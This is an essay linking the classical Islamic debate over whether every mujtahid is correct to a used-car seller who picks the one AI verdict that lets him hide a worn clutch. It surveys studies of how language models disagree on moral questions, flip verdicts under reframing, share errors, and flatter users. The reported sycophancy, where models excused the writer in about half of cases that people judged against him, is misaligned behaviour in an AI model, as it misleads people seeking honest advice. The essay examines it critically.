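The husband need not leave his wife if a judge has already ruled that the marriage is valid. The judge may not separate the couple even if he later changes his mind about *khul'*. Al-Ghazali's reason is that if one probable opinion could cancel a judgment based on another, a third could cancel the cancellation, and so on without end, so nobody could rely on a court. He makes an exception for a judgment that contradicts a text or another conclusive proof, which later judges should overturn.

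'Umar followed the same principle when he let his earlier inheritance decision stand and decided the next case differently. Al-Ghazali defends letting judgments stand by pointing out what would happen to the courts otherwise. Infallibilists can't explain the principle just by saying that the earlier judgment was correct when the judge gave it and so needs no correction. On their view, the mujtahid who remarried his wife was also correct at the time, yet al-Ghazali makes him leave her unless a judge has ruled on the marriage.

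Fallibilists can give the same defence. A judge may now think that his earlier decision probably missed God's ruling, but his new opinion is only probable too, and his successor may return to the old one. If he reopened the case, he would have a somewhat better chance of being right about one couple, but every other couple would have less reason to trust the judgment they had received. The rule leaves some mistakes in place, and a fallibilist has to accept that.

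### The imam who told both sides that they were right

The Zaydi imam Abu 'Abd Allah al-Mahdi (d. 970) invoked the infallibility of ijtihad to quiet unrest among his subjects near the Caspian Sea, whose communities followed different authorities. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica, the Daylamites supported the teachings of al-Qasim ibn Ibrahim (d. 860), while the people of Gilan followed al-Nasir al-Utrush (d. 917).

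The doctrine that every mujtahid is correct had an obvious appeal for al-Mahdi, because it let him tell the two communities that neither of their authorities had been wrong. Both authorities were dead, and both were revered descendants of the Prophet. A fallibilist could have let the communities go on exactly as before by saying that one of the men had been wrong and that God had excused him, but each side would probably have asked which man was wrong.

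The episode shows that infallibilism could be politically useful, and it supports Zysow's suggestion that the doctrine helped to unite the Zaydis. But it does not show that they adopted it for this purpose. Iranica attributes the doctrine's following among them to the influence of the Mu'tazilis, who had their own theological reasons for believing it. The later Zaydi scholar Ibn al-Wazir described another way to reconcile such divisions, and at least one twentieth-century Zaydi author argued for fallibilism.

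### Where each doctrine spread

In his foreword to Zysow's book, Gleave explains why fallibilism had the advantage in solidly Hanafi Central Asia, while infallibilism survived in more mixed regions. Fallibilism let people accept that other schools existed, and that their jurists were justified in their reasoning, without accepting that all of them were right. Where several schools coexisted, the doctrine that all of them were correct may have been more useful.

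This is plausible, but there are several exceptions. Al-Khatib al-Baghdadi, Abu Ya'la and al-Shirazi were fallibilists who worked in Baghdad, where several schools competed for students and posts. The Twelvers lived for centuries as a minority among Sunnis, yet rejected infallibilism throughout. Theology may explain the Central Asian pattern equally well. The Samarqand Hanafis on whom Zysow relied most carefully fitted their legal theory to their theology, and they had little sympathy for a doctrine that the Mu'tazilis had championed.

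A jurist can believe that only one answer is right without assuming that his own school has it. Al-Shafi'i held this view and still told jurists to listen to their opponents. Someone might still argue that fallibilism makes people partisan, because a Hanafi who believes in a single right answer will tend to assume that his own school has it. The story of al-Kasani raising his whip against a colleague fits this argument.

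Infallibilists, who held that every mujtahid is correct, could be partisan too, by denying that a rival was a mujtahid, as the young al-Ghazali did with Abu Hanifa. In Nishapur, where al-Ghazali studied and later taught, Hanafis and Shafi'is fought violently in the twelfth century. They were fighting partly over power and local prestige, which neither side would have given up on being taught that both schools were right.

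The regional pattern does not support the argument either. If Zysow is right, fallibilism was strongest where Hanafis had few rivals. Any peace in those places, or violence in a mixed city, could therefore be due to the number of competing schools rather than to either doctrine.

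## Relying on one AI system's moral verdict when others disagree

Suppose a man is selling a used car with a worn clutch, which a careful buyer would notice on a test drive. He asks five AI systems whether it would be wrong to say nothing about the clutch. Four answer yes and one answers no, and he follows the one that answered no.

His position is a little like that of a layperson with conflicting fatwas, but this is only an analogy, because the classical theorists wrote about human jurists interpreting God's law. Recent writers on AI and Islamic law mostly discuss whether software may issue fatwas or practise ijtihad, which is a separate question. Mohamed, Masuwd and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can Artificial Intelligence Perform Ijtihad?* that AI cannot be a mujtahid because it lacks moral agency and legal responsibility. The older dispute still offers two ways to understand the car seller's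 situation, and the evidence on how AI systems behave affects both.

### How often the systems disagree

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, agree on many moral questions. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 scenarios to five models from different companies: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. All five gave the same verdict on 79 scenarios. They split on the other 21, which included torturing a suspect to find a bomb, pushing someone off a footbridge to stop a trolley, and editing human embryos. On average, 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models agreed on these 21, which implies about fifteen 4–1 splits and six 3–2 splits. The car seller's result is therefore the usual kind of disagreement among five systems, at least in this small sample.

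Madur warns that the models may have memorised standard answers to famous cases such as the trolley problem. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four somewhat older models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) on less familiar cases, using 2,939 everyday disputes posted in early 2025 on a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. The models chose among five verdicts, such as blaming the writer, the other person or nobody. Pairs of models agreed on between 63% and 77% of the disputes. Some of the extra disagreement must come from having five possible verdicts instead of two.

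Models can also agree more than people do. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, gave 500 short moral questions to human annotators and to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2. Pairs of these models agreed 91% of the time and pairs of humans 88%. On questions about everyday wrongdoing, both groups also picked the principles behind their verdicts from a list that included harm, honesty and promise-keeping. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap in chosen principles was 0.69 between models, 0.42 between humans, and 0.35 between models and humans. The models seem to share a way of justifying moral verdicts that differs from the human one, although the reasons they state may not be what produced the verdicts.

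All these rates depend on the questions asked. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes over 300,000 scenarios that forced twelve models to put one value ahead of another. Models from different companies systematically favoured different values, a difference that an easy set of questions would have hidden.

### When a system disagrees with itself

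The car seller might get a different answer from the same system if he told the story differently. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this by rewriting the Reddit disputes without changing the underlying conflict. Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as asking the same question again did. Changing the point of view altered 24.3%. These changes included retelling the story in the third person, and keeping the first person but dropping the forum's usual phrasing.

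The form of the request mattered at least as much. Asking for an explanation before the verdict rather than after changed 22.8% of verdicts on the unaltered stories. When the models received only the story, with no instruction to choose a verdict, 55% of the results differed from the original ones, although another model had to sort these free-form replies into categories. The models then blamed the writer in 9% of cases, down from 38%, and often gave no verdict. This last format is probably closest to how the car seller would ask.

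In one dispute, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which made her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. The researchers then replaced his closing question with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, and three of the four switched to blaming him.

Madur's result was more reassuring, since each model gave the same verdict on at least nine of ten pairs of scenarios that described the same situation in different words. But ten pairs is a very small sample, and paraphrasing is a milder test than changing who tells the story. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) adds that a model can pass paraphrase tests while its moral stance still depends on whether the wording is positive or negative. The car seller could get opposite verdicts by asking whether he should mention the clutch and then whether he may leave it out.

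For a fallibilist, a system that gives opposite verdicts on the same facts is wrong at least once. An infallibilist has reason to worry too. Al-Ghazali let a mujtahid change his mind when he became convinced of a different view, but retelling a case in the third person instead of the first gives nobody a new reason to think it acceptable to stay silent about a clutch.

### Whether the systems share their mistakes

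Researchers need to know the right answer to tell whether two systems make the same mistake, so most of the evidence comes from questions outside ethics. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option about 60% of the time, whereas choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

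Studies of legal questions and forecasting show similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote often missed the correct answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

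*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) converts such correlations into a number of independent votes. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of *r*, their votes are equivalent to *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Kohli asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes and five to about two. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong together.

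Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, question how much of this agreement is excessive. Models may fail together just because some questions are hard. When they accounted for difficulty on the same set of multiple-choice questions, most of the excess agreement disappeared. But they found excess agreement among OpenAI's models only when the sample also included other companies' models. If every model in a sample makes the same mistake, the question looks hard. They conclude that the data are compatible with either explanation.

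Which explanation is right makes little difference to the car seller. If his question misleads most systems, four matching answers are weak evidence, even if the systems have nothing else in common.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) provides the nearest evidence about moral advice. It tested eleven models on posts from the same Reddit forum. When the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models told him he was not at fault 51% of the time on average. A Reddit vote doesn't establish moral truth, but the result suggests that many systems lean towards the person asking. If so, the car seller, who followed the only verdict in his favour, should trust it less than a verdict against him.

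### What a four-to-one split is worth to a fallibilist

A fallibilist would say that at least one of the car seller's five systems is wrong, provided they answered the same question. If one answer assumed that the buyer would bring a mechanic and the others did not, all five could be right for the cases they covered. Otherwise the seller has a reason to check. He could see whether any answer includes a law or fact that the others leave out, retell the story from the buyer's side, and ask someone who has recently bought a used car.

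He might also wonder how likely the majority is to be right. Suppose he began by thinking the two answers equally likely, and each system is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The probability of this exact split is then:

- 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 0.072, if the four are right
- 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 0.0057, if the four are wrong

The first is nearly thirteen times as large as the second, so the majority is right with a probability of about 93%.

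If the four share their errors completely, they count as one system. The seller then has one opinion on each side, both equally reliable, and the probability is 50%. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that a majority vote of a large group of perfectly correlated models is wrong as often as a single model.

The probability changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Chance that the four are right |
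|---|---|
| All five are independent and right 70% of the time | 93% |
| As above, but on one question in ten the four share a single answer | 77% |
| The four always share a single answer | 50% |
| All five are independent, but right only 40% of the time on this kind of question | 23% |
| The four always share a single answer, and the fifth is right 90% of the time | 21% |

In the second row, the four systems share an answer on only one question in ten, but those questions account for most of the cases in which all four are wrong. This is because four independent systems would all be wrong together less than 1% of the time, while a single shared answer is wrong 30% of the time.

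Nobody knows which row describes the car seller's question. The 70% is only an illustration, because there is no agreed list of correct moral answers to test a system against. The studies of shared errors make the first row hard to believe, but they don't show that the four count as only one vote. The last row gives a fallibilist reason to prefer the more learned mufti, since one reliable adviser's opinion can be better evidence than the opinions of several less reliable advisers who repeat each other.

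The fallibilist can therefore accept that the minority system may be right. He objects to the seller choosing it without any reason to think it is. If the seller prefers its answer only because it lets him keep quiet about the clutch, his preference is not evidence about whether silence is wrong.

### What an infallibilist would ask instead

If infallibilism applied to AI systems, the seller could be blameless and correct in following any qualified one. The 93% would not be the probability that silence is wrong, because no answer would exist until a qualified reasoner had formed an opinion. Counting systems would show which opinion was more common, just as counting jurists would show whether more were Hanafis or Shafi'is.

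Disagreement could still be useful to an infallibilist, who also considers it an error to miss a conclusive text. If a law requiring sellers to disclose known defects appears in four systems' answers but not in the fifth's, the fifth answer may be missing something that settles the legal question. The seller should read the law, even if it appears in only one answer.

Once he has ruled out such mistakes, the infallibilist would ask whether the system he followed was qualified and had examined the question as fully as it could. Shared errors matter on this view too, because if every system has learned from the same incomplete material, they may all miss the same law, and he could not tell this from their agreement.

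### Whether infallibilism can apply to an AI system

Al-Ghazali's infallibilism needs a lawgiver who makes the reasoner's opinion binding, a qualified reasoner, and a question without a conclusive answer.

The lawgiver is the hardest of these to supply. In al-Ghazali's theory, a jurist's opinion has authority because God told the jurist to act on it. A Muslim who asks about Islamic law believes in such a lawgiver, but would still need evidence that God lets people treat a program's output like a jurist's opinion. Someone who asks a secular moral question may not believe in any lawgiver.

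The company that built the system is a poor substitute. It may specify how the system should behave, but *Stress-Testing Model Specs* found that such specifications contain contradictions and leave much open to interpretation. Two systems could each follow a reasonable reading of their company's specification and still give opposite verdicts. Each might then be correct by the company's standards, but a company cannot make it right to deceive a buyer by allowing its product to approve the deception. A state could pass a law protecting people who rely on a certified AI adviser, but this would settle only whether the seller was liable.

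Someone might drop the lawgiver and say that moral truth depends on what each person sincerely concludes. This would be a kind of infallibilism, but only the seller's own opinion would count, so he could not make silence right by adopting a verdict he had not thought through.

The second condition, that the reasoner be qualified, is partly easier to meet. An AI system with access to good sources might have much of the learning that al-Ghazali required, since he did not insist on memorisation. It would also have to rank the sources and notice when one overrides another. Researchers can test these skills.

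Al-Ghazali also considered character, telling people not to accept a serious sinner's rulings. Mohamed and colleagues include integrity, intention and accountability before God among a mujtahid's qualifications, and *IslamicLegalBench* (2026), a test of how well models know Islamic law, cites similar reservations about relying on AI for religious guidance. Even if a secular user doesn't care whether an adviser has pious intentions, he has reason to care whether its answers are aimed at being right or at pleasing him, and the studies of flattery make this a practical concern.

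Full effort is harder still to establish. Al-Amidi's jurist stops when he senses that he can do no more, but an AI system stops when it has produced an answer, and how much computation it uses depends partly on settings that the company or the user chooses. Madur turned on the models' reasoning modes, in which they generate text before answering, and counted the tokens (words or pieces of words) in that text. Claude averaged 33 tokens per question and Qwen 2,639. The higher count does not mean that Qwen tried harder in al-Amidi's sense. Madur also found that Qwen's reasoning mode changed its verdict on 9% of scenarios.

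More reasoning does not reliably make verdicts steadier. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four extended-reasoning models, which still changed about 19% of their verdicts when the form of the request changed. One of them, QwQ-32B, often went back over its reasoning but was the least stable of the four. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), thirteen models produced nearly the same profile of moral reasoning on six quite different dilemmas. A human jurist who did this might be applying a consistent method, but he might also be reciting a formula. An infallibilist therefore can't judge whether a system examined the question properly by how thoughtful its explanation sounds.

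The third condition holds only for some questions. A law may settle whether the seller has to disclose the defect, and then any system that misses the law is wrong. If no law applies, the condition can hold on an Ash'ari view of ethics but is much harder to meet on a Mu'tazili one. Disagreement among AI systems doesn't show which view is right. Unanimity doesn't prove that a question has a conclusive answer either, since all five systems may have learned the same opinion.

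Fallibilism requires less of the systems. If there is a fact about whether silence is wrong, at least one of two opposed verdicts is mistaken, even if the systems are not sincere, qualified or able to understand the question. Two thermometers that give different readings for the same room can't both be right, though neither is trying to measure anything. However, fallibilism's claim about excuse doesn't carry over as easily as its claim about error.

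### Who is answerable for the mistake

Fallibilists excuse a jurist's error because he was responsible for searching for the correct ruling and did so properly. This excuse makes little sense for an AI system if, as Mohamed and colleagues argue, such a system cannot bear responsibility. *Challenges of Using Artificial Intelligence in the Process of Shi'i Ijtihad* (2024) also lists accountability among the obstacles to using AI in legal reasoning. People can still be at fault for an AI system's mistake, but their duties differ from the jurist's.

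The company is responsible for how it built and tested the system. If it knew that the system tended to agree with whoever was asking, but sold it as an impartial adviser, it could not claim honest error. If it had tested the system carefully and warned users about what it found, it would have a much better excuse. An organisation that offers the system to the public as a source of moral or religious advice has a similar duty to check that the system is fit for that use.

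The car seller is responsible for what he asked and how he used the answer. He should have described the clutch honestly and not kept asking until some system told him what he wanted to hear. A layperson who follows a mufti can say that he trusted someone he had good reason to think was qualified. The seller can say this only if he has some evidence that the system is reliable on questions like his, and a fluent answer is not evidence of that.

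A layperson who consults a mufti gets an answer from someone who has considered the case and takes responsibility for the answer. The seller does not get this from the AI system, even if he and the company both do their duty. The company's engineers worked on the system in general and never considered this car or this buyer, so unless the seller thinks about the question himself, no one who can be held responsible has done so. He therefore cannot rely on the system as fully as a layperson may rely on a jurist. He has to read the reasons on both sides and decide whether he could defend his silence to the buyer.
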